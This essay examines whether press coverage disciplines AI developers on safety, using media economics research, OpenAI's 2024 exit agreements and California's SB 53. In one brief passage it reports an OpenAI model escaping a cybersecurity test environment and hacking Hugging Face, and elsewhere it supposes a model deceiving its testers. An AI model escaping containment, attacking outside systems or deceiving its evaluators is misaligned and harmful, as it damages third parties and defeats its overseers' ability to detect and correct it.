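# Does Press Coverage Discipline AI Companies on Safety?

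## What it means for the press to discipline a company

Companies sometimes change their conduct because the press has reported on it, or because managers fear that it will. Such a change counts as discipline only if it would not have happened, or would have happened later, without coverage or the prospect of it. If a company would have fixed a fault just as soon anyway, the press did not discipline it, even if articles about the fault appeared first. Economists had paid little attention to the press's influence on companies when Dyck and Zingales published *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (2002). Researchers in finance, accounting and management have since measured how coverage affects misconduct, disputed decisions and executives' jobs.

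The same question arises for AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX.

### Who controls the AI developers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires the company to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

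Control in practice may look different. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the two boards were virtually identical and the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive. The exception was the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and has no vote on the company's board. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company, with shares and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

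Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as financially disinterested, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a single special share gives the company's co-founders 50.1% of that vote. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and that neither can vote those shares on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's majority is less secure than it looks.

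Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed. Founders dominate the remaining two companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk runs SpaceX. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Anthropic's share classes to the methods of both men. SpaceX became an AI developer by merging with Musk's company xAI, and then raised $75 billion in its first public sale of shares (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

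Ownership matters because it determines whose bad opinion can hurt a company. People who buy Anthropic shares on the exchange can sell them after reading a damaging story, and enough sellers will push the price down, but those buyers cannot outvote the founders. A few trustees or foundation directors with a duty to a public mission could act on a story that did not concern investors, though it is uncertain whether they would.

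### Safety conduct

A developer's safety conduct is what it does about harm from its models. It includes testing models before release, building safeguards, reporting incidents, deciding whether to release a model at all, and keeping or breaking its published commitments. Some of these choices are the formal responsibility of a particular person or body inside the company. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

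Most of the older research concerns managers who enriched themselves at the expense of shareholders. These victims owned part of the company and had good reason to complain. Unsafe AI can also cause third-party harm, meaning harm to people who don't buy from, invest in or work for the developer.

There is some precedent for coverage changing what a company does in such cases. Dyck and Zingales describe how the major American networks broadcast a tape in March 1988 of a tuna boat killing hundreds of dolphins. Environmental groups organised a boycott, and in April 1990 the food company Heinz promised to sell only tuna caught without killing dolphins. Its two largest competitors followed within hours. Yet marketing research suggested that shoppers would choose the cheaper can even if the difference was a penny. Dyck and Zingales conclude that Heinz's managers were partly protecting their own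 standing with neighbours, friends and children. The change took two years, though, and the networks had footage of the harm, which may not exist in other cases.

### Exposure, reversal and deterrence

Coverage can reveal a problem that only insiders knew about, which is an achievement in itself but not yet discipline. The tuna broadcast exposed the killing of dolphins in 1988, but Heinz kept buying the tuna for two more years.

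A reversal occurs when a company undoes or corrects a specific decision after the press reports it. Dyck and Zingales describe SK Telecom, a very profitable South Korean company that was passing its profits to two firms almost wholly owned by its chairman and his relatives. An activist group drew attention to the arrangement, the *Financial Times* picked up the story, and a public campaign for shareholders' votes followed. The directors gave in in March 1998. It is hard to say how much the newspaper contributed, since the activists were collecting votes at the same time.

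Deterrence happens before anything is published, when a manager who expects a story decides against the misconduct. That leaves nothing to report, so the best evidence of deterrence sometimes comes from removing the threat. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, used to approach poorly run companies in private and warn that it would publish their names if they did not improve. In 1991 several chief executives persuaded the fund to try a gentler approach without the publicity. Only two of the twelve companies it targeted that year reached acceptable agreements, and three resisted even a meeting. CalPERS went back to publishing names in 1992. The sample is small, and the fund was asking for better management rather than trying to catch wrongdoers, but the episode suggests that the prospect of coverage had helped persuade companies to improve.

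### The manager's calculation

A simple model connects reversal with deterrence. It comes from a later paper on corporate abuses in Russia, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, which adapts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. A manager is considering an action that would bring a personal benefit but might damage the manager's reputation and lead to legal punishment. The manager refrains only if

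**expected private benefit < Σ (pᵢ × RCᵢ) + π × P**

Here i stands for an audience whose opinion can hurt the manager or the company: customers, investors, staff, officials or the wider public. RCᵢ is the reputational cost if that audience learns of the action, and pᵢ is the probability that the audience hears the news and believes it. Σ means that the products for all the audiences are added up. On the legal side, π is the probability that the authorities enforce the law, and P is the punishment if they do.

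Coverage can change each of the four quantities on the right.

- It raises pᵢ by spreading the news. Reach is only half of this, because the audience has to believe the report. Dyck and colleagues compare an accusation of plagiarism in an email from an unknown organisation with the same accusation in the *New York Times*.
- It raises RCᵢ when the reporting is harsh. In 2003 the press revealed the pay of Richard Grasso, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, and even the most pro-business newspapers condemned it. Directors who had approved the pay changed their minds, and Grasso lost the job.
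- It raises π by embarrassing officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, began asking the exchange about its pay practices only after the *Wall Street Journal* had published the story. A regulator makes a calculation much like the manager's: inaction saves effort and earns the company's gratitude, until people notice the inaction.
- It can raise P, since juries and officials with discretion over a penalty are aware of public feeling.

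As an invented example, suppose that a manager at an AI developer could gain 10, in whatever units the manager cares about, by skipping a round of safety testing. The reputational damage would be 20 if customers found out and 40 if investors did, and the legal punishment would be 60. The manager thinks each of these three outcomes has a probability of 0.05. Then suppose that reporters start to follow the company closely, which raises the probability of being found out to 0.3 for both customers and investors, and the probability of legal punishment to 0.1.

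| | Little coverage | Close coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Investors | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
| Legal punishment | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| **Expected cost** | **6** | **24** |

With little coverage, the manager skips the tests because the expected cost of skipping them is 6 and the benefit is 10. Close coverage raises the expected cost to 24, so the manager runs them.

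If a rival is about to release a competing model, so that skipping the tests is worth 30, the same coverage fails to discipline the company, because 24 is less than 30. The coverage would work again only if the probability that customers and investors find out rose above 0.4, or the probability of enforcement rose above 0.2. A race between developers can therefore cancel the effect of the press even if the reporting does not decline.

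The investors' row may be too high. In the Russian cases the manager gained what the investors lost, so investors had good reason to be angry. But an AI developer that releases a model early may make its investors richer. If they do not mind the skipped tests, their row drops to zero and the expected cost under close coverage is 12, only slightly more than the benefit of 10. In the race, 12 would be far too little, and even if every customer were certain to find out, the total would be only 26.

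Harm to third parties is not a term in the inequality, so it affects the manager's calculation only to the extent that some audience cares about it or some law punishes it. Dyck and colleagues similarly argue that exposure puts pressure on a company only where the community shares the norm the company has broken.

They also expect reputation to matter more when a company needs it soon, such as when it is about to raise a large sum. AI developers need very large sums. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That ought to make the company sensitive to what investors read. But it has just raised about $117 billion by selling shares, and a company with that much cash can ignore a week of bad press more easily than one about to raise money.

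Everything on the right-hand side is the manager's estimate at the time of the decision. A manager who believes the chance of exposure is 0.05 when it is really 0.3 goes ahead with the misconduct and is surprised by the story. Dyck and colleagues chose Russia in the late 1990s partly because its managers had grown up with Soviet newspapers and were unlikely to allow for what a free press could do to them. Reversals should be most common in places like that, where managers underestimate reporters. Where managers have learned to expect exposure, there may be few reversals even though the press has more influence.

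Once the story is out, backing down can repair only some of the reputational damage. Leaving legal punishment aside, the manager should reverse the decision if the damage this would repair is greater than the gain it would give up. A manager who gained 10 from the decision should reverse it if doing so would repair 15 of the damage, but not if it would repair only 5.

### Separating cause from correlation

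If a researcher collected a hundred corporate scandals and found that companies reversed course more often when newspapers covered them, this would not show that the coverage caused the reversals. Worse conduct attracts more reporters, but it also attracts more regulators, lawsuits and angry shareholders, any of which could have forced the change. Coverage and reversals would therefore be correlated even if executives ignored the press.

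Chicago Booth, Zingales's business school, published an account of the Russian study in which he describes an experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would trigger coverage of a random selection of abuses and see what happened. Nobody can run this experiment, so researchers look instead for an instrument, something that shifts coverage but affects conduct only through coverage.

The Russian study used the shareholdings of the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that researched abuses at companies it part-owned and gave the results to Western journalists. The fund had bought its shares before adopting this strategy and before most of the abuses occurred. Its ownership was therefore close to random with respect to later abuses, but it greatly increased press coverage of them. In 1998 the oil company Sidanco and the Moscow telephone company MGTS both tried to issue cheap shares to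 parties linked to insiders. Hermitage had a large stake in Sidanco and none in MGTS. Credible international publications ran 14 articles on Sidanco and three on MGTS. The Sidanco issue failed, while the MGTS issue went through quickly. Across the full sample, the extra coverage from Hermitage's ownership also made abuses more likely to be reversed.

The argument depends on Hermitage having influenced companies only through the press, which is open to doubt. The fund brought dozens of lawsuits and lost nearly all the Russian ones. Its head, Bill Browder, said the lawsuits were valuable for their publicity, which is consistent with the argument. But in its fight with the gas company Gazprom, the fund also persuaded other investors to sign over the votes needed to demand an audit, which a newspaper could not have done. With this instrument, the estimated effect of press coverage may therefore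 include some of what Hermitage achieved as an active shareholder.

Another method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Economists have applied it to the closure of local newspapers. If recorded violations at local firms rose from 10 to 14 a year in towns that lost their paper, and from 10 to 11 in similar towns that kept theirs, the estimated effect of the closures would be the rise of 4 minus the rise of 1, or 3 violations a year. This estimate depends on the assumption that violations would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns if no paper had closed.

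### Why AI cases are harder to judge

Neither method transfers easily to AI developers. The Russian sample had 98 abuses, but there are only a handful of large AI developers, and they differ in ownership, products and customers. With so few companies, one unusual chief executive could account for an entire apparent pattern.

There is also no control group. When a newspaper reports that one developer cut its testing short, managers at the others read the article too, and may quietly check their own procedures. This is good for safety but makes the effect of the coverage hard to measure, because if every developer improves, a comparison between them shows no effect even if the story caused all of the improvement.

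Anyone who assembles AI controversies from memory or from the archives will find too many successes, because a story that forces a company to retreat leads to follow-ups, interviews and perhaps a book, while one that the company ignores is soon forgotten. Dyck and colleagues avoided the worst of this bias by starting from a Moscow investment bank's weekly bulletin of possible abuses, including many that the foreign press had not covered. A study of AI developers would need a similar list of safety decisions, compiled by someone who did not depend on newspapers. The record also leaves out some successes, such as problems that a company fixed after a reporter's first phone call, before anything was printed.

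The remaining option is to examine cases one at a time, carefully checking the dates, what other pressures the company faced, and what its rivals did in the same months. If a developer announces a fix the day after a story appears, it may have planned the fix weeks earlier. Finding out usually requires internal documents or accounts from insiders.

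## How a safety problem inside an AI company becomes known to reporters

An employee, financial analyst, academic or opposing lawyer usually notices corporate misconduct before reporters do, and reporters learn about it from that person or from a document. Researchers have counted how often this happens with accounting fraud, which resembles a neglected safety problem in that insiders know far more than outsiders and often have reasons to keep quiet.

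### Who uncovers accounting fraud

In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) took 263 frauds from the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) enforcement announcements between 1987 and 2002 and searched an archive of nearly 8,000 publications for earlier allegations. According to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the press had alleged 75 of the frauds, or 29%, before either the company or the SEC announced anything.

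Most of those 75 stories repeated what an analyst had written or a lawsuit had alleged, which Miller calls rebroadcasting. Reporters' own investigations, based largely on non-public sources, accounted for just over 10% of the 263 cases, or fewer than two frauds a year across the American business press. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a story contained new information but hardly moved after a rebroadcast, presumably because investors had already reacted to the analyst or the lawsuit. Customers and junior staff don't read analysts' notes, though, so a rebroadcast story may still be the first they hear of the problem.

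Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, made one of the original discoveries in the mid-1990s by answering an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. The seller was a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while telling the public that it was doing well.

Miller's list includes only frauds that the SEC pursued, so a fraud that everybody missed isn't on it. CJR also cites an SEC official who said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. If so, reporters helped put some of the frauds on the list.

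*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The economists read about 800 articles on each case to identify who exposed it. In roughly 30% of cases the company exposed itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 frauds, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, and the SEC 7%. When the frauds were weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to 24%, because the frauds reporters exposed tended to be larger.

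These shares depend on a strict rule that credited the media only if the article did not attribute its information to any source, even an anonymous one. A story based on a leak therefore counted as an employee's discovery, although the employee might have achieved nothing without the reporter. But some of the cases credited to the media may have begun with a secret tip.

Breaking a fraud story seems to help a journalist's career. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had broken one with 154 others in similar jobs at the same publications. Within a year, 18% of the first group had been promoted, compared with 10% of the second. The numbers are small, and the economists conclude that the incentive exists only for very large frauds at very famous companies. The leading AI developers are famous enough to meet the second condition.

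Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Employees are more likely to expose fraud when they can be paid for it. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such claims are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

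### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

An outsider can sometimes find misconduct without a leak. In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor, published a study showing that many companies had misreported the dates on which they granted stock options. The *Wall Street Journal* based a prize-winning investigation on it (University of Iowa, 2021). The newspaper's choice of which companies to name affected which ones were sued. Shareholders were less likely to sue companies that the *Journal* had not reported on but that were about as likely to have backdated options, according to research described in *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

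Reporters can test an AI product much more easily than they can check a company's financial accounts. Anyone who signs up can use a released chatbot, so a reporter can pose as a thirteen-year-old, or ask for help making a weapon, and publish the reply. The reporter needs no source, and readers can repeat the test, which makes the story easier to believe.

Tests like these work best on common failures. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. The probability that a reporter sees this at least once in n test conversations is

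**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ**

If a model gives a certain piece of bad advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, a reporter who tests it in 200 random conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing that advice. A skilled reporter would do better by targeting likely weak points. But at a company hosting ten million conversations a day, the model would give the bad advice about 1,000 times a day, and the company could look for it in its own records.

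A reporter also learns little from an AI product about how the company made it. A chatbot that went through six months of safety testing and one that went through none may answer the same question identically. Outsiders cannot watch a training run, try a model the company uses only internally, or sit in the meeting where managers decide that a risk is acceptable.

Sometimes a safety problem spreads beyond the company where it began. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Because the incident harmed another company, people outside OpenAI had their own evidence of it. If the model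 had stayed on OpenAI's computers, the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice the problem and disclose it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires some disclosure from companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. All of the companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Reporters cannot obtain these incident reports through public records requests, because the law exempts them. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, but a reporter who reads one might not be able to tell which company had the incident.

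Court filings can be more specific. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Sam Altman in a declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of certain company practices. Readers should weigh the accusation knowing that Musk owned a competing developer and Markov had gone to work for Anthropic. Lawsuits also reveal only what is relevant to the dispute, so a safety problem that nobody sues over may never appear in a filing.

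### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 several prominent people left OpenAI and would not discuss why. On 17 May Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in Vox (2024), reporting that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted that day.

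At least one person, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

OpenAI first gave Piper a statement about employees who left without signing. People close to the company said the statement described a change of policy. When Piper asked whether this was true, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never used the provision and he had not known about it. In a message to employees that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

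Piper's second story appeared on Wednesday 22 May and drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox found Altman's signature on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to take back equity. Kwon had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI's representatives resisted when the employees asked for more time to find a lawyer.

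The documents also showed a second form of pressure, exclusion from equity sales. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could sell their equity only when it organised a sale. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it would exclude him from future sales. Altman could therefore say truthfully that the company had never taken anyone's equity, even though the employee still risked being unable to sell his.

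That evening OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. The reversal took six days and ended on Thursday. OpenAI told former employees in writing that day that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the papers, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed.

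Going by Kwon's message, OpenAI might have changed the terms anyway. Kokotajlo had left in April, about when Kwon's team is supposed to have caught the problem, so his refusal may have alerted them. But that spring an OpenAI representative still told a departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book". The concessions also grew with the coverage. The first apology dealt with equity, and the release from the promise not to criticise came only after the second story. A plan already under way would not easily explain that sequence. At the least, the coverage seems to have made the change quicker and broader.

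Employees would get the credit for this discovery under the rule that Dyck and colleagues used. They supplied the documents and bore the financial risk. Piper read the documents closely enough to notice the signatures, and published them where other employees, whose good opinion OpenAI needed, would see them.

The reversal allowed many former employees to criticise OpenAI, but it did not release them from their duty of confidentiality. A former employee could now call the company reckless but might still be unable to describe the incident that led them to think so. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns.

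The public accusations were correspondingly vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Bing users could not tell who was right, and a reporter would have needed the testing records or someone willing to describe them.

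### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report a violation of the law. They are a poor fit for AI safety because a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

SB 53 partly fills this gap in California. Any employee can report a violation of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 gives developers new legal duties. For example, a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about it. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

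But the danger must be extreme. The developer's activities must create a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would count. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, one user at a time, would be hard to fit into this definition.

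SB 53 does not protect contractors, even though developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more, though lawyers disagree about how much. The Institute for Law & AI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages, while an article in Tech Policy Press criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages.

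Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The most important limit for the press is that journalists are not on this list. The law forbids developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from going to anyone on it, but not contracts that stop them from talking to a reporter. Employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests. If a protected warning reaches the newspapers, it will probably do so later, through an official investigation or a lawsuit.

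Congress had still not passed an equivalent law by August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The employee would not have to show that the danger is illegal or could kill 50 people. The amendment would extend this protection to contractors. A third proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

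Legal protection for whistleblowers may not change much. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had any effect on how often employees exposed fraud. Their data end in 2004, which is early to judge the law, but the contrast with healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive large rewards, is striking. SB 53 offers no reward, and an AI company employee with valuable equity may lose money by speaking out even if the company never retaliates, because a damaging story can lower the value of the shares.

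Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Other employees deciding whether to speak up cannot know whether she was fired for raising concerns.

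### What reporters are likely to find and miss

Reporters should readily learn about harmful behaviour that ordinary users encounter often. They should also hear about problems that harm an outsider who can recognise the cause, as Hugging Face could. Those victims have no equity at stake and have signed no exit agreement.

Whether a problem inside an AI company reaches reporters depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of telling a reporter in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks that year is about 92% if 500 people know and about 2.5% if five do. Many people knew about OpenAI's exit agreements, since the company presented them to employees as they left. The agreements still stayed out of the press for about five years because the same threat kept everyone quiet, so the chances were not independent.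 Once a few people had talked, the written terms made the story easy to prove.

A decision to shorten a safety test is more likely to involve five people than 500, and it may leave no document as clear as a contract. If nothing goes wrong, there is no victim to complain, and the public may never learn that the company took an unnecessary risk. Accounting fraud, by contrast, tends to come out eventually because the money runs short.

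Whether reporters learn of a problem also depends on where their contacts work. *When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, suggests that local papers are well placed to discover misconduct because they are close to a company's employees and suppliers. It also notes that the press concentrates on more visible companies. By the same reasoning, a fault at OpenAI, which has many former employees willing to talk and a famous chief executive, is more likely to be reported than the same fault at a smaller developer. A count of published scandals would then make OpenAI look worse than its rivals even if its conduct were no different.

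The hardest safety problems to report are those the developer has not found. If a model successfully deceives its testers, no employee can leak the deception and no internal document records it. A reporter could still discover that the tests were too weak to detect such deception, but only with help from someone who understood the tests.

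## What decides whether the problem is reported, and how

A reporter who learns of a safety problem at an AI developer still has to find time to investigate it and persuade an editor to run the story. The article may be gentler or harsher than the facts justify. Economists have measured some of the influences on whether companies' problems are reported and how harshly, mostly in industries other than AI.

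### Advertising

*Don't Believe the Hype* (Gurun and Butler, 2012) examines whether newspapers are less critical of local companies. It introduces the question with two articles about a June 2004 deal in which May Department Stores, of St. Louis, agreed to buy the Marshall Field's chain. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* quoted May's chief executive calling it "a banner day", while the *Wall Street Journal* reported that May was paying far more than any analyst had predicted.

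They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 330,000 stories that eight local newspapers, the *Journal* and a newswire published between 2002 and 2006. They then scored each outlet's monthly coverage of each company:

**slant = −100 × (negative words ÷ total words)**

A score closer to zero means gentler coverage. The average was about −1.7, or 1.7 negative words in every hundred. When several outlets wrote about the same company in the same month, newspapers within 100 miles of its headquarters used about 0.5 fewer negative words per hundred than the others.

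Gurun and Butler found that advertising explained local papers' positive coverage of companies better than two other possible reasons. Spending $100,000 on local newspaper advertising in a month was associated with coverage about 15% more positive on their measure. They found little support for the idea that short-staffed papers were copying press releases. Nor did papers seem to be trying to please readers who worked for the company, since they were harsher on companies with more employees.

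A company with good news also has more reason to advertise, so this correlation could be misleading. To address this, Gurun and Butler used the average advertising of other companies in the same industry as an instrument. If most retailers are buying more space in local papers, any one retailer probably is too, whatever its own news. With this instrument, the estimated effect of local advertising more than tripled, while national advertising no longer had a detectable effect. The method would fail if newspapers flattered one retailer in the hope of attracting the others. Gurun and Butler think this less likely, because companies don't need to pay for flattery they can get free.

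Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, opened in Pittsburgh and St. Louis in October 2003 and competed with the local papers for that advertising. Afterwards, the tone of both papers' coverage of a company depended more on how much it advertised, especially if it was local.

Not reporting a problem is worse than reporting it in gentle terms. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, examined how much American newspapers reported on car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls make a good test because drivers want to know that their brakes may fail, while the manufacturer would prefer less publicity. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

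This finding is the closest to AI safety because the neglected news was about physical danger. But a recall is already public, and the manufacturer has to notify owners even if the local paper ignores it. If a newspaper drops a story about an AI fault that its own reporters discovered, the public may not hear about the fault at all.

Advertising can also affect the news without anyone applying pressure. Hu (2024), in *Financial News Production*, compares what different news organisations publish about the same company and finds that swings in advertising revenue change the quantity and quality of the news. A newspaper that loses a large advertiser may have to lay off the reporter who covers AI, even if the advertiser had no interest in the subject.

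### Licensing deals and lawsuits

AI developers also pay publishers for permission to use their articles. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Other publishers have sued, including the *New York Times*, which accused OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 of copying its articles without permission.

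No published study appears to have measured whether licensing deals change how publishers cover AI, so any effect has to be inferred from other industries. Research on advertising gives some reason to expect little effect at the largest publishers. Gurun and Butler's instrumental-variable analysis showed no effect of advertising in national papers, and News Corp's deal is worth about $50 million a year, roughly half a percent of its revenue.

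Licensing may make publishers more dependent than advertising does, though. Supplying the articles costs a publisher almost nothing, so nearly all the money is profit. There are also fewer buyers, since only a handful of AI developers can afford large licences, whereas a newspaper that offends one department store can sell space to another. A small publisher may end up like the Pittsburgh paper after Craigslist arrived, particularly if its readers start getting their news from chatbots. The AI developers would then be offering to replace income that they were taking away.

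Vox published Kelsey Piper's critical reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements even though Vox Media was presumably negotiating a licensing deal with OpenAI at the time. Vox Media announced the deal on 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second story. But the leaked documents made this a story any editor would have wanted. A deal is more likely to affect a borderline story, and people outside the newsroom would never know that such a story was missing.

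Lawsuits could bias coverage in the opposite direction, because a publisher that is suing OpenAI may benefit if the public sees the company as reckless. Even if its reporters ignore the lawsuit, OpenAI's defenders can cite it to discredit them, which makes audiences less likely to believe the story and lowers pᵢ in the manager's calculation. The *Times* also licenses its articles to Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, so a suspicious reader could accuse it of being too hard on OpenAI and too soft on Anthropic.

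A researcher could test for these biases by comparing how several outlets covered the same AI incidents and checking whether the differences between them changed after one signed a deal. Comparing publishers that have deals with those that do not would be less reliable, since publishers that already like AI may be more willing to sign.

### Access

Managers and employees also often give journalists information in return for favourable coverage, according to Dyck and Zingales. They expect this to damage the press's credibility in the long run, but an individual reporter may care more about getting the next interview.

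Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, measured how reporters' working relationships with companies affect coverage of mergers. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* both reported on 651 of the deals in the 1997–2016 sample. Comparing two articles about the same deal removes differences in tone caused by the deal itself. Xu assumed that reporters had a working relationship with the acquiring company if they had written about it at least twice in the previous year. Their articles contained about 37% fewer negative words than those by other reporters.

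An acquirer's shares rose more when a reporter with ties to the company, such as a shared university or a connection on Twitter, covered the merger, but the extra gain disappeared after about 40 trading days. This counts against the explanation that these reporters simply understand better why a merger makes sense, because investors who trusted their articles should then have done well. Their articles also contained fewer numbers and vaguer language.

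Editors might also assign reporters with good contacts to cover the better deals. Xu therefore looked at cases where such a reporter had left for a better job shortly before the merger, which made it a matter of luck whether the company got a friendly writer. The difference in tone remained, though the test used only 320 articles. Reporters with ties to companies were also more likely to leave journalism for jobs in the industries they had covered.

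These ties affected how the newspapers wrote about a merger but not whether they covered it. Coverage depended mainly on how large and dramatic the deal was. This finding is reassuring only for events that are widely known. If only one reporter has heard about a safety problem, that reporter's reluctance could keep it out of the news.

Some writers give the company a veto. According to ProMarket, most case studies taught at Harvard Business School are written with the company's explicit consent. The cases tend to be positive and rarely discuss lobbying.

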